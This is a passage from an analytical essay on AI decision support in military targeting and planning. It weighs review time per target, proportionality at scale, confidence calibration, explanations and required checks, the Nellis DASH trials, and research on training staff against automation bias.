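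Those intervals don't measure how long a reviewer had for each target, because many people can work at once. If *R* reviewers each spend 12 hours a day only reviewing, and *c* of them must check each of *N* targets a day, each check can last 720*R*/(*cN*) minutes. The number of reviewers in the Iran war is unknown, so all the staffing figures in the table are assumptions.

| Assumed reviewers | 1,000 targets a day, one look each | 1,000 a day, three looks each | 433 a day, one look each | 433 a day, three looks each |
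|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 min | 1.2 min | 8.3 min | 2.8 min |
| 20 | 14.4 min | 4.8 min | 33 min | 11 min |
| 100 | 72 min | 24 min | 166 min | 55 min |

A targeting cell of twenty reviewers, the size Probasco described, would have had about 15 minutes for each target on the first day. That is enough time to compare two satellite images, but probably not to work through the whole case for a strike again.

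The actual review time per target could be lower. It would halve if reviewers had to consider two proposals for every target struck. Work also arrives in bursts. If a third of the first day's targets came up in a single hour, with ten of the twenty reviewers on shift, each target would get 1.8 minutes. But staff had reviewed many fixed sites long before the war, so they could have spent much more time on those in total. Counting that earlier work is less reliable because reviews become outdated as sites change, as Minab shows.

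There is also reason to doubt that volume forces hasty approval. One person who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 1,000 in about five and a half hours. Spending ten minutes on each would take 14 people, each working a 12-hour shift. Qualified reviewers may be scarce, and ten minutes of review is worth little if the data is bad. But a military that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can presumably assign 14 people to check them, so failing to do so is a staffing choice.

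### When every target is lawful

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that fast target production would be dangerous even if reviewers had all the time and information they needed and never approved an unlawful target. The law of war prohibits certain attacks, such as those aimed at civilians, but it does not require anyone to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike everything the law allowed, a restraint that software weakens.

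Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale by comparing a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day, or 18,250 a year, about 180 times as many. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military advantage, and commanders apply it to one attack at a time. At an assumed average of one civilian death for every ten strikes, the human process would lead to 10 deaths a year and the AI system to 1,825, and every strike might pass the test. Checking each target more carefully would not change those totals, because there would be no errors to catch.

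Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical, and the step from more targets to more strikes is open to challenge because aircraft and munitions also limit a campaign. An army that can strike only 1,000 targets could use a longer list to pick those with the fewest civilians nearby. Armies flattened cities by bombing long before they had such software, and Shereshevsky himself asks whether, in a bitter urban war, an army without it would destroy much less or would simply work up to the limit of what its people could manage.

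How a commander uses a longer target list depends on how headquarters measures success, and a staff that reports targets struck per day has little reason to be selective. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official who also testified at the September hearing, told O'Connor that militaries now use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. O'Connor notes that Iran was still striking US forces nearly nine months into the war.

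Shereshevsky and Shany consider, as one remedy, a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on decision-support tools. The rule could make a strike presumptively unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allow civilian harm only when the target is of high value. They think "high value" would be hard to define and that the rule could encourage defenders to hide more of their forces among civilians. A commander could also avoid the rule by doing the same work without the tool, even if the tool would have identified the target more accurately.

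### Field reports beside experiments

Field reports cannot show what share of a tool's errors reviewers catch, because reporters usually learn of an error only after people have died and almost never hear about a bad target that an officer removed. Experimenters can measure this share because they plant the wrong recommendations themselves. Field reports also rarely allow a comparison with what would have happened without the tool.

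In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia, and reports that civilian harm rose when it came into use. These findings count against claims that AI had made strikes there safer for civilians. They do not show that Project Maven caused the rise, because the Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the project began.

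According to Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Hehir campaigns for limits on such weapons, but if she relays the answer correctly, it is a problem for supporters of the technology as well, because a military must know which strikes involved AI to show that AI made them more precise.

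Yet the reports describe influences that the aircraft-recognition experiments left out, such as an order to skip the evidence, a cut-off that a commander lowered on a slow day, and a warning stuck for years in an unconnected database. Researchers could build these into a staff exercise. For example, they could give two groups the same targets, some of them wrong, and order one group to check every file and the other to check only a few basic facts. The difference in errors caught would show how much the order mattered. The errors that the first group missed despite having the evidence and the time to find them would be a better measure of bias.

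## Explanations, confidence figures and required checks

Ordering officers to check every file achieves little if the tool shows them nothing to check against. Designers can add several features, any of which could help a planner whose draft sends tanks over a weak bridge. The tool might give reasons, for example that the route is the shortest one hidden from enemy observers. It might cite its sources, so that the planner can open the engineers' report and find the line about the bridge. A confidence figure would help the planner decide which part of the draft to check first. The tool might also state its known limits, for example that it has no bridge data from the past month.

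Users can ignore explanations and confidence figures. A required check is harder to ignore, because they must judge or verify something before accepting the output. For instance, a planner might have to choose a route before seeing the tool's suggestion.

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory call this subject agent transparency and sort what a tool can display into three levels: its proposal, the reasons for it, and the predicted outcome, including how uncertain that is. The third level is easy to leave out of a plan. For example, a draft may give the reason for sending tanks by the northern road but omit that they could arrive anywhere between four and six in the morning. The scheme helps designers notice such gaps, but it does not establish whether people make better decisions when a tool displays more information.

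### When a confidence figure is calibrated

A tool's confidence figures are calibrated if each figure roughly matches how often the outputs marked with it are correct. For example, about 80 per cent of outputs marked 80 per cent should be correct. Testing this requires a record of the confidence figures and the actual outcomes. The table illustrates the test with invented numbers for 1,000 labels from a detection model whose confidence figures are the same in fog as on clear days.

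| Stated confidence | Labels | Right on clear days | Right in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 45 (45%) |
| 80% | 200 | 160 (80%) | 120 (60%) |
| 95% | 700 | 665 (95%) | 490 (70%) |

On clear days the confidence figures are calibrated and save work. Analysts with time to check only 300 labels can choose those marked 60 or 80 per cent, which contain 80 of the 115 errors, while a random 300 would contain about 35. In fog, the 300 labels marked 60 or 80 per cent contain only 135 of the 345 errors. The other 210 are among the unchecked labels marked 95 per cent.

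Confidence figures can be well calibrated without helping analysts choose what to check. A model that put 88.5 per cent beside every label on clear days would be perfectly calibrated, since that is its average accuracy on those days, but the identical figures would not show analysts which labels were more likely to be wrong.

Text from a language model is harder to judge, partly because readers already treat good writing as a sign of quality. When an officer writes a detailed paragraph about a bridge, the detail is some evidence that the officer has read about it. A language model predicts likely words, so it can produce the same detail just as easily without a source. War on the Rocks warns that this may get worse as models improve, because persuasive reasoning can hide a weak assumption.

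If staff ask a model how sure it is, the answer is only more generated text. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, note that current estimates of a model's uncertainty often remain overconfident even when its answer is wrong. Another method uses the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote. But a word can have a low probability just because a synonym would have fit equally well, and a model may assign a high probability to a bridge's outdated load limit.

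Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, tested confidence scores in quiz tournaments between teams drawn from 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence, and the other gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87 per cent.

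When players and agents disagreed, the agents' confidence was almost useless for telling who was right. This is not very surprising, because disagreements tend to occur on hard questions, and the organisers had chosen questions that both sides would find difficult. But staff would most want the figure to help when they disagree with a tool. The example also shows a problem for a headquarters that buys tools from several vendors, since a confidence figure of 93 from one tool does not necessarily indicate a better chance of being right than an 87 from another.

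### What people do with uncertainty and warnings

In an experiment, Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 American adults without medical jobs eight hard medical questions. Each question came with an answer from a language model, and half the answers were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a figure for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

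Shading individual words raised agreement with the model from 67 to 73 per cent, with no sign that the effect depended on whether the model was right. The diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it opened links on 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent without any uncertainty display, and searched the web on 25 per cent, compared with 34 per cent. Accuracy was 66 per cent without a display and 62 to 65 per cent with one, a difference that chance could explain.

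Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without looking elsewhere. That is possible, because accuracy did not measurably fall. But the diagram came from the same model as the answer, so an analyst who consults it instead of a second report loses an independent source. The experiment also can't show that the amount of detail caused these effects, because the three displays looked quite different and used different methods of estimating uncertainty.

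The wording of uncertainty statements may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal phrase had a smaller effect.

Users are usually told an AI tool's limits before they start work. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to rate an AI system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Each prediction came with a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. Beforehand, some participants saw no examples, while others saw confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. An intelligence section would want a similar warning about AI analysis of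 its drone images.

The warning had a limited effect. People who received it gave different ratings, case by case, from people who had seen no examples, but the calibration of their trust differed on only three of the six measures of system performance that the researchers used. Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people happened to see mattered much more than the briefing they had read, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Participants saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31 per cent of the variation in the gap between trust and the system's actual performance, against 3 per cent for the briefing. But performance differed between the sets, so the gap would have varied even if trust had not. If everybody had rated every case 70 out of 100, they would have been 20 points too trusting with a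 set in which the system was right half the time, and exactly calibrated with one in which it was right 70 per cent of the time. In the raw trust ratings, which avoid this problem, the set explained 6.4 per cent of the variation and the briefing added another 5.4. Participants also never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the study did not measure reliance directly.

### How an explanation can hide an error

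Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that approximates the first. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in their position paper, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, that such an explanation can't match the original model completely, because it would then be the original and nobody would need the explanation. They would rather have experts verify a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results. They accept that explanations help developers find faults, but object to using them to win users' trust.

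An explanation may accurately describe a tool's reasoning and still not reveal an error made before that reasoning began. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour for each. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and so suggested replacements for the wrong ingredient. The figures did not show this error, so participants had to check the picture to find it.

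The planner at the river has the same difficulty. The tool can correctly describe the northern road's length and cover from view as reasons to choose it, yet fail to mention the bridge.

Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once, in one version with a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. Others met one of three required checks: they had to click to see the suggestion, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds. A further group had no AI. (Each person worked under two designs, drawn at random from a set of nine that included three the paper does not report.)

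| | No AI | Explanation at once | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

People who could find the right ingredient about half the time on their own found it only 8 per cent of the time after receiving wrong advice with an explanation. This does not prove that the explanation caused the drop, because no group saw the advice without an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite other experiments that suggest explanations can increase over-reliance. Explanations take effort to work through, so people tend to skip the content and treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the tool is competent.

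In the quiz tournaments, explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12 per cent more often. But players also trusted explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although correct answers were instead associated with coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question. A citation therefore helps planners who open the document, but may mislead those who are reassured just because there is one. A Microsoft review of about 50 papers (2024) found that explanations designed to help people verify an answer reduced over-reliance.

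In the Israeli targeting experiments, extra source data was associated with a smaller gap between AI and human sources, but that is not evidence of better checking.

### What a required check costs

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the checks raised the share of right answers after wrong AI advice from 8 to 27 per cent, still well below the 49 per cent that people reached without AI. Over all questions, the checks made almost no difference (57 per cent against 56).

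Those results are consistent only if the checks reduced accuracy when the AI was right. With wrong advice on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that accuracy after correct advice fell from about 72 to about 67 per cent. The checks raised *d*, the share of errors that people correct, but also *f*, the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. For a tool that was right 75 per cent of the time, the two effects roughly cancelled out. A headquarters might still want the checks if following a wrong label does more harm than discarding a right one. With a more accurate tool and the same *d* and *f*, the checks would lower overall accuracy.

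Participants found the designs with checks more complex. They also trusted them slightly less (3.72 against 3.91 on a five-point scale) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), though neither difference was statistically significant. A correlation gives clearer evidence of a trade-off between satisfaction and performance, since people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A vendor who refines a tool by asking users what they like could end up removing the checks.

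Buçinca and colleagues also worry that checks mainly help people who enjoy hard thinking. After wrong advice, fully correct choices (the right ingredient and the best replacement) rose from 2 to 11 per cent among those people and from 3 to 6 per cent among the others, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, so the inequality is less clear than it appears in the paper's summary.

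The quiz players had to answer first on every question with AI help, but when one of the two agents agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team still failed to adopt a correct answer in 64.5 per cent of cases. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An analyst who has written down "decoys" and sees one tool agree may stop looking, even if a second tool shows a different label on the same screen. Overall, though, the teams with AI did better than either the players or the agents alone, and their errors on these questions fell from 28 to 18 per cent over successive rounds.

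The more obvious drawback for a targeting cell is the time lost. A wait of 30 seconds on each of 1,000 proposals adds up to more than eight hours of staff time, and it would take up over 40 per cent of a 72-second decision. The wait also achieves nothing if the officer spends it on the telephone. A requirement to enter specific information would be harder to evade. For example, the software could make a planner enter the bridge's load limit and the date of the report it came from before accepting a route.

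An easier option may be to leave out part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, one with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, presumably because people had to work out the missing part themselves. A planning tool could show a route with its distances and leave the planner to add up the fuel. However, the result may not carry over to decisions such as how to cross a river, which, unlike finding the shortest path, have no single right answer.

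### What "viable" meant at Nellis

The Nellis trial, known as DASH-3, compared software-generated plans with human ones. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, it took place at an unclassified site in downtown Las Vegas. Six companies and one military team brought software. The problems included planning a strike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a drifting Navy ship.

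The headline comparison is uneven because it sets the best AI tool against human performance in general. That tool's plans were viable 97 per cent of the time and took less than a minute, against 48 per cent and about 19 minutes for humans. Henley gives no figure for the other tools. The average tool might have scored much lower than 97 per cent, and the best human team much higher than 48.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, described further limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under pressure by giving them an hour to solve problems outside their usual training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing papers, and the people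 forgot parts of them while the best software retained the contents. The "less than a minute" figure also leaves out the work of cleaning the data and translating the written guidance for the software. The winning vendor did this in the experiment, but in a real headquarters somebody would have to do it, possibly in the middle of the night.

"Viable" is the least certain part of the result. The official phrase is "viable and tactically valid", and Henley does not explain who scored the plans, what rules they used, how many plans they scored or whether they knew which ones came from software. If "viable" means only workable, as War on the Rocks takes it, then it is a minimum standard, and two viable plans may differ greatly in how many aircraft they lose or how easily the enemy could guess them.

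A plan can also appear viable because the briefing data are wrong. The scorers presumably judged plans against the same data that the software used. If a spreadsheet had listed a destroyed bridge as intact, a route over it would have matched the data. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, but a plan without invented content can still rely on an outdated entry in the briefing.

In the previous trial, DASH-2, software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a general who said that not all the plans were viable and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Air University describes the same trial more favourably, with accuracy "on par with human performance", and adds that one change to an algorithm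 would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. DASH-3 did not fully include weather, and organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand, so the 97 per cent figure is weak evidence that the earlier kind of error has gone.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who began as a sceptic, said that seeing "80% solutions" increased her trust. Henley presents the general rise in trust as a success, which it may have been, but does not report whether participants trusted the better tools more than the worse ones or caught the plans that would not have worked.

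A follow-up in May 2026, called MASH, combined three functions. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, the software categorised incoming data, matched forces to it and then generated plans. The results were still being analysed, and the article gives no viability rate. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission*, reports a "remarkable increase in the volume and quality" of plans in the second week, also without figures. By then the developers had changed the tools in response to feedback and the operators had had a week's practice, so either could explain the reported improvement. Chaining functions also means that each one has to be more reliable. If each of three steps were right 97 per cent of the time and any error spoiled the plan, about 91 per cent of the plans would be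 sound, and the person at the end would see only the last step.

Staff who received such plans would still have to check the dates of the data used, the weather, the enemy's likely response and whether each plan does what the commander wanted. Giving a source beside each figure for fuel or bridge capacity would make the dates quicker to check. A single confidence figure for the whole plan would not, because it is unclear what would have to happen for the plan to count as right. Even if 97 per cent of plans were viable, a batch of ten would contain at least one unviable plan about a quarter of the time, assuming the errors are independent. If staff used the 18 minutes or so that the software saves to check three plans, they would have about six minutes for each, which is enough to look up a bridge but not to war-game a river crossing.

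## What tests of training have found

A planner can look up a bridge in six minutes, but has to think of doing so and take in what the report says. Training could help with both, but "AI training" can mean at least four things. An operating course teaches staff to load data, write a prompt and pass a plan on. AI literacy lessons teach what a kind of tool can do, how it fails and how to check it. In practice with errors, staff judge a mix of right and wrong outputs and then learn how they did. In verification training, staff repeat a routine, such as opening the source for every bridge, until they follow it unprompted. A required check enforces a similar step through the software.

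One would expect these to affect the three kinds of mistake differently.

| What the training changes | Commission errors | Omission errors | Unjustified rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill in operating the tool | No improvement, perhaps more as use gets easier | No improvement | Falls if staff avoided the tool because it was awkward |
| Knowledge of how it works and fails | Fall where staff recognise the conditions for failure | Fall if staff learn what the tool cannot detect | Falls or rises, depending on whether staff also learn its strengths |
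| Experience of its errors, with feedback | Fall if practice includes wrong output | Fall if practice includes missing alerts | Rises if practice contains nothing but errors |
| Habits of verification | Fall if the check can expose the error | Fall only if staff also look when there is no alert | Falls when a check confirms an odd-looking output |

### What a warning achieves

Much of the evidence comes from the Berlin Institute of Technology, where researchers put engineering students in charge of a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and gave a diagnosis and a suggested repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had two minor tasks to do at the same time.

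In the first experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), 42 students used a version of an automated fault-diagnosis aid after a long session on finding faults by hand. The aid was always right during practice, but the researchers warned the students that it could be wrong and told them to check every diagnosis. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it. Of 14 students who worked without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

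The students looked at more than 90 per cent of the necessary readings throughout, so they had not ignored the warning. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had looked at every reading that contradicted it. Those who caught the error slowed down when readings contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual. The researchers suspect that these students looked at the readings without taking them in. All 11 would have passed a course that drilled students to open the right displays and tested them by counting clicks.

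Training about automation bias itself has done somewhat better. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone under different instructions. Explaining automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors, plausibly because people remember the lesson when they see a recommendation on the screen but have nothing to remind them when an alert is missing. In the corps at the river, such a course might lead the planner to question the northern route but leave the analyst unaware of the bulldozers at the southern ford.

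### Meeting the failure in advance

In studies published in 2006 and 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothee Hüper and Dietrich Manzey compared participants who encountered an aid's false diagnoses during training with participants who were only told that the aid could fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look for problems any more than the others did when the aid reported none. The researchers concluded that such training reduces complacency but does not necessarily remove it, though the 2008 experiment had only 24 participants.

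Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested the opposite failure, in which the aid misses a fault, on 23 students. All were warned that the aid could fail. During training, it missed two of ten faults for about half of the students and none for the rest. In the test, students who had experienced misses made about a third more checks per minute while the aid was silent. When it first missed a fault, 18 per cent of them also overlooked it, compared with 80 per cent of the students who had only been warned (apparently two of eleven and eight of ten).

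The training made no difference to commission errors. At the end of the test the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost equal numbers in the two groups. Bahner and colleagues conclude that a course has to include failures of every function that staff will use. For Maven, that would mean separate practice with unmarked vehicles, wrongly marked vehicles and wrong text beside the picture.

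The trained group's advantage also disappeared quickly. Only 22 per cent of the students who had only been warned overlooked the second fault the tool missed, because they had learned the same lesson from the first. So training with failures mostly spares people their first mistake in real use. That gain is modest in a simulator but matters more in a targeting cell, where the first mistake may kill someone.

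Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested a larger group of 88 students. Half received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of their session, and all received one at the end. Of the 44 who had seen the early error, 2 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44. The number of correct diagnoses in between, either 5 or 20, made no detectable difference. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports the same experiment as its second, so it does not separately confirm the result.

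This is the best support for practice with errors, but it comes from few people. If one student in each group had behaved differently, the result would have been 3 against 8, which is not statistically significant. The failure also came in the same session as the test, only minutes or a couple of hours earlier.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review Manzey later wrote with Parasuraman, says that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is fair if it means that a warning alone is not enough, or that none of these courses eliminated both kinds of error. But several of these experiments did reduce particular errors, so it would be too strong to say that training cannot reduce the bias.

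None of the listed measures in these two Berlin experiments counted how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so a student who became suspicious of everything would have looked like a success. Evidence from medicine gives some reason to worry about such excessive suspicion. After a day's training in reading bowel scans with computer assistance, radiologists found more of what they were looking for, but they also raised more false alarms and took longer.

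### Short lessons and finding faults

Practice with failures takes hours of simulator time, so a short lesson would be an attractive substitute. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople’s Reliance*, randomly assigned members of the public to receive either no tutorial on machine learning or one of several that differed in interactivity and coverage. The tutorials led people who were already fairly good at the task to rely less on the model for cases unlike its training data, where such a model is most likely to fail. This suggests that a lesson about a model's errors in snow would help an analyst who can already recognise a tank, but would do little for one who can't.

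*To Err Is AI!* (2024), which grew out of a 2022 thesis by Abri Bharos at Delft University of Technology, tested whether people would rely on an AI system more appropriately after a debugging exercise in which they critically examined its performance. The 234 participants relied on it less afterwards, but not more appropriately. The researchers suggest this happened because people saw the system's weaknesses too early. In the terms used for the officer and the tool, *d* may have risen, but *f* rose too.

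Neither experiment used a language model, and the Berlin aid had a small, fixed set of ways to fail. A language model can invent a fuel figure in one paragraph and misread a date in the next, so training is less able to give staff experience of every failure. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Those who received deliberately wrong recommendations in some cases still diagnosed less accurately than those who received no deliberately wrong ones, so the 20 hours were not enough to protect them. The trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, because all the participants had taken the course.

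Seeing errors may not be enough to curb overreliance on chatbots either, since the people who rated a consistently wrong AI assistant as unreliable mostly kept following it.

### Accountability and a second person

Commanders who cannot spare staff for a course may instead tell them that they will be held accountable for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this approach with professional pilots in airline-type cockpits and found that imposed accountability did not significantly affect performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors, but this finding came from a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

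Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success with students in a separate experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Professional pilots are already accountable for their flying, so being accountable to an experimenter as well may have added little. Officers are probably more like the pilots in that respect. It also matters what officers are accountable for, because an officer who answers only for late strikes has a reason to check the tool's advice less.

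Mosier and colleagues also found that some pilots, when describing their decisions afterwards, recalled cues that had never been there. If an instructor asks a planner the next day whether he checked the bridge, the planner may honestly give a wrong answer.

In Skitka and colleagues' study of students, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation missed and to follow it when it was wrong. Two people who each independently caught 60 per cent of errors would together catch 84 per cent, so the equal error rates suggest that crew members either overlook the same things or leave some of the work to each other. Parallel work on professional pilots also found that the bias persisted in crews, despite improved displays and training in verification.

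### When a decision aid applies

To reject fewer good outputs and catch more bad ones, staff must be able to tell the two apart, and a general attitude to the tool is not enough for that. *Trust in Decision Aids* (1998), by Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman, proposes a way to teach this skill. It models trust as an argument with grounds, a conclusion and exceptions. For example, a planner might argue that the tool will choose a passable road because it has done so in earlier exercises, unless its bridge data is old. The strength of the conclusion is a probability, which should change as the planner learns more about the situation, sees the output and checks it.

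On this view, a course should teach the conditions in which a tool does well or badly, and how to decide whether a check is worth the time. Suppose accepting a wrong route does as much harm as a 200-minute delay, discarding a right one does as much as a 50-minute delay, and a check takes 10 minutes and always shows whether the route is right. If *p* is the planner's estimate of the probability that the route is right, the expected harm, in minutes of delay, is 200(1 − *p*) for accepting it unchecked and 50*p* for discarding it unchecked. The planner should therefore accept the route if *p* is above 95 per cent, discard it if *p* is below 20 per cent, and check it otherwise.

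If an approaching enemy makes every minute of delay four times as harmful, the same 10-minute check does as much harm as a 40-minute delay would otherwise. Accepting the route is then better than checking it if it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right, and discarding it is better if the likelihood is lower, so checking is never the best choice. An instructor could use such examples to show why a good officer checks a route in routine conditions but accepts a similar one under fire.

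The Berlin results are evidence against the assumption that a check reliably shows whether an output is correct. If a planner might read the engineers' report and miss the load limit, the check is worth less than the calculation suggests. Staff can also estimate *p* only from outputs that they later learn were right or wrong.

### An exercise for a planning staff

An exercise could supply those outputs. The following design draws on the evidence above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

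Each planner judges 50 statements from draft plans, such as a route, a fuel requirement or an arrival time. Instructors know the right answer to each, and the planner can find it in the exercise documents within a few minutes. Discussion of whether a plan is wise comes afterwards. Ten of the statements are wrong, a rate of 20 per cent, which is the same as the rate of missed faults in the Berlin training. The instructors tell the planners this rate and say that the real tool's rate is different.

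| | Looks ordinary | Looks odd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The tool might suggest a 40-kilometre detour that looks odd but is correct, because it avoids a culvert that cannot carry tanks. It might also give a fuel figure that looks ordinary but is wrong, because it assumes roads when the march goes across fields. A third of the odd-looking statements in this mixture are wrong, compared with a seventh of the ordinary-looking ones, so planners have good reason to check an odd statement, but not to reject it just because it looks odd. Planners also get five situations in which the tool failed to give a warning it should have given.

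Before accepting or rejecting a statement, the planner writes down the figure found in the source and where it was. This guards against looking at the source without noticing what it says, and against falsely remembering having checked. Feedback after each decision shows the passage that settles it, including when the planner was right to accept the statement.

An exercise that contained only errors would give full marks to a planner who rejected everything, and would teach planners that odd-looking output is always wrong. A mixed exercise can also hide excessive rejection if it gives a single score. Suppose one planner corrects 6 of the 10 errors and wrongly overrides 2 of the 40 correct statements, while another corrects 9 and overrides 5. Both score 44 out of 50.

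If both planners kept the same habits with a real tool that is right 95 per cent of the time, the one who overrides less would be right about 93 per cent of the time and the more suspicious one about 88 per cent. Accepting every output would give 95 per cent. The more suspicious planner does better than the other only if following a wrong output does nearly five times as much harm as discarding a right one. That may be true of a strike near a block of flats but is unlikely for a fuel estimate, so instructors should report separate scores for errors caught, right outputs discarded and missing warnings noticed.

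Ten errors are too few to grade one planner. A planner who catches 6 of 10 could easily have a true rate anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent. For a section of six planners, the margin is about 12 percentage points either way if their judgements are independent, which is narrow enough to show whether the section has a serious problem.

To test whether the exercise works, a headquarters would randomly assign some planners to it and others to an ordinary briefing of equal length. Both groups would later judge the tool's outputs without feedback. The outputs would contain errors at the tool's normal rate, including some kinds that neither group had practised spotting.

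### From students to officers, and from one day to the next year

The Berlin students had clear readings that always contradicted a wrong diagnosis, whereas a planner may have two reports that disagree with each other as well as with the tool. But officers know their work far better than a student who learned a simulator the day before, and Chiang and Yin's result suggests that people with more skill gain more from a lesson. The West Point cadets' better performance fits that idea but cannot confirm it, because they were not randomly assigned to their training. It is reasonable to expect practice with errors to help officers, but not to produce the drop from 20 to 5 per cent seen in Berlin.

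Less is known about whole staffs. The crews in the flight experiments sat side by side, whereas a plan passes from desk to desk, and people might check it less carefully if they assume that the next person will check it too. Researchers expected to see this in inspectors, but inspectors who were told that somebody else would repeat their inspection put in as much effort as when they worked alone. A headquarters could run part of the exercise as a relay, plant an error at the detection stage and see who stops it. If the planners score well alone and the error still reaches the commander, the remedy is to make one named person responsible for the check rather than to give everybody another course.

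The evidence is weakest on whether the effects of training last until the tool is used. Most of the Berlin tests took place on the same day as the training. In a later experiment with a similar simulation, 45 people trained for three and a half hours and took a three-hour test a week later. Each trained with an aid that was fully reliable, prone to misses or prone to wrong diagnoses. Those who had trained with misses were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, so what they had learned still applied to only one kind of failure. The differences in trust that the training had created disappeared during the test.

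A week is short compared with a posting of two or three years, and the tool may change during that time. Staff who learned in spring that a model invents unit strengths may be using a different model by autumn that seldom does this but relies on old maps. Until someone measures how long the effect lasts, a headquarters could repeat a shorter version of the training every few months and after each change of model, using errors the current tool has made.

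## How armed forces train staff to use AI

In May 2026, the US Marine Corps made an AI course compulsory for every Marine, active or reserve. The online course takes about 45 minutes, and Marines must complete it once, by 31 December. Later recruits have a year after finishing entry-level training. By comparison, the physicians whom Qazi and colleagues tested had completed 20 hours of AI training, and wrong recommendations still made their diagnoses less accurate.

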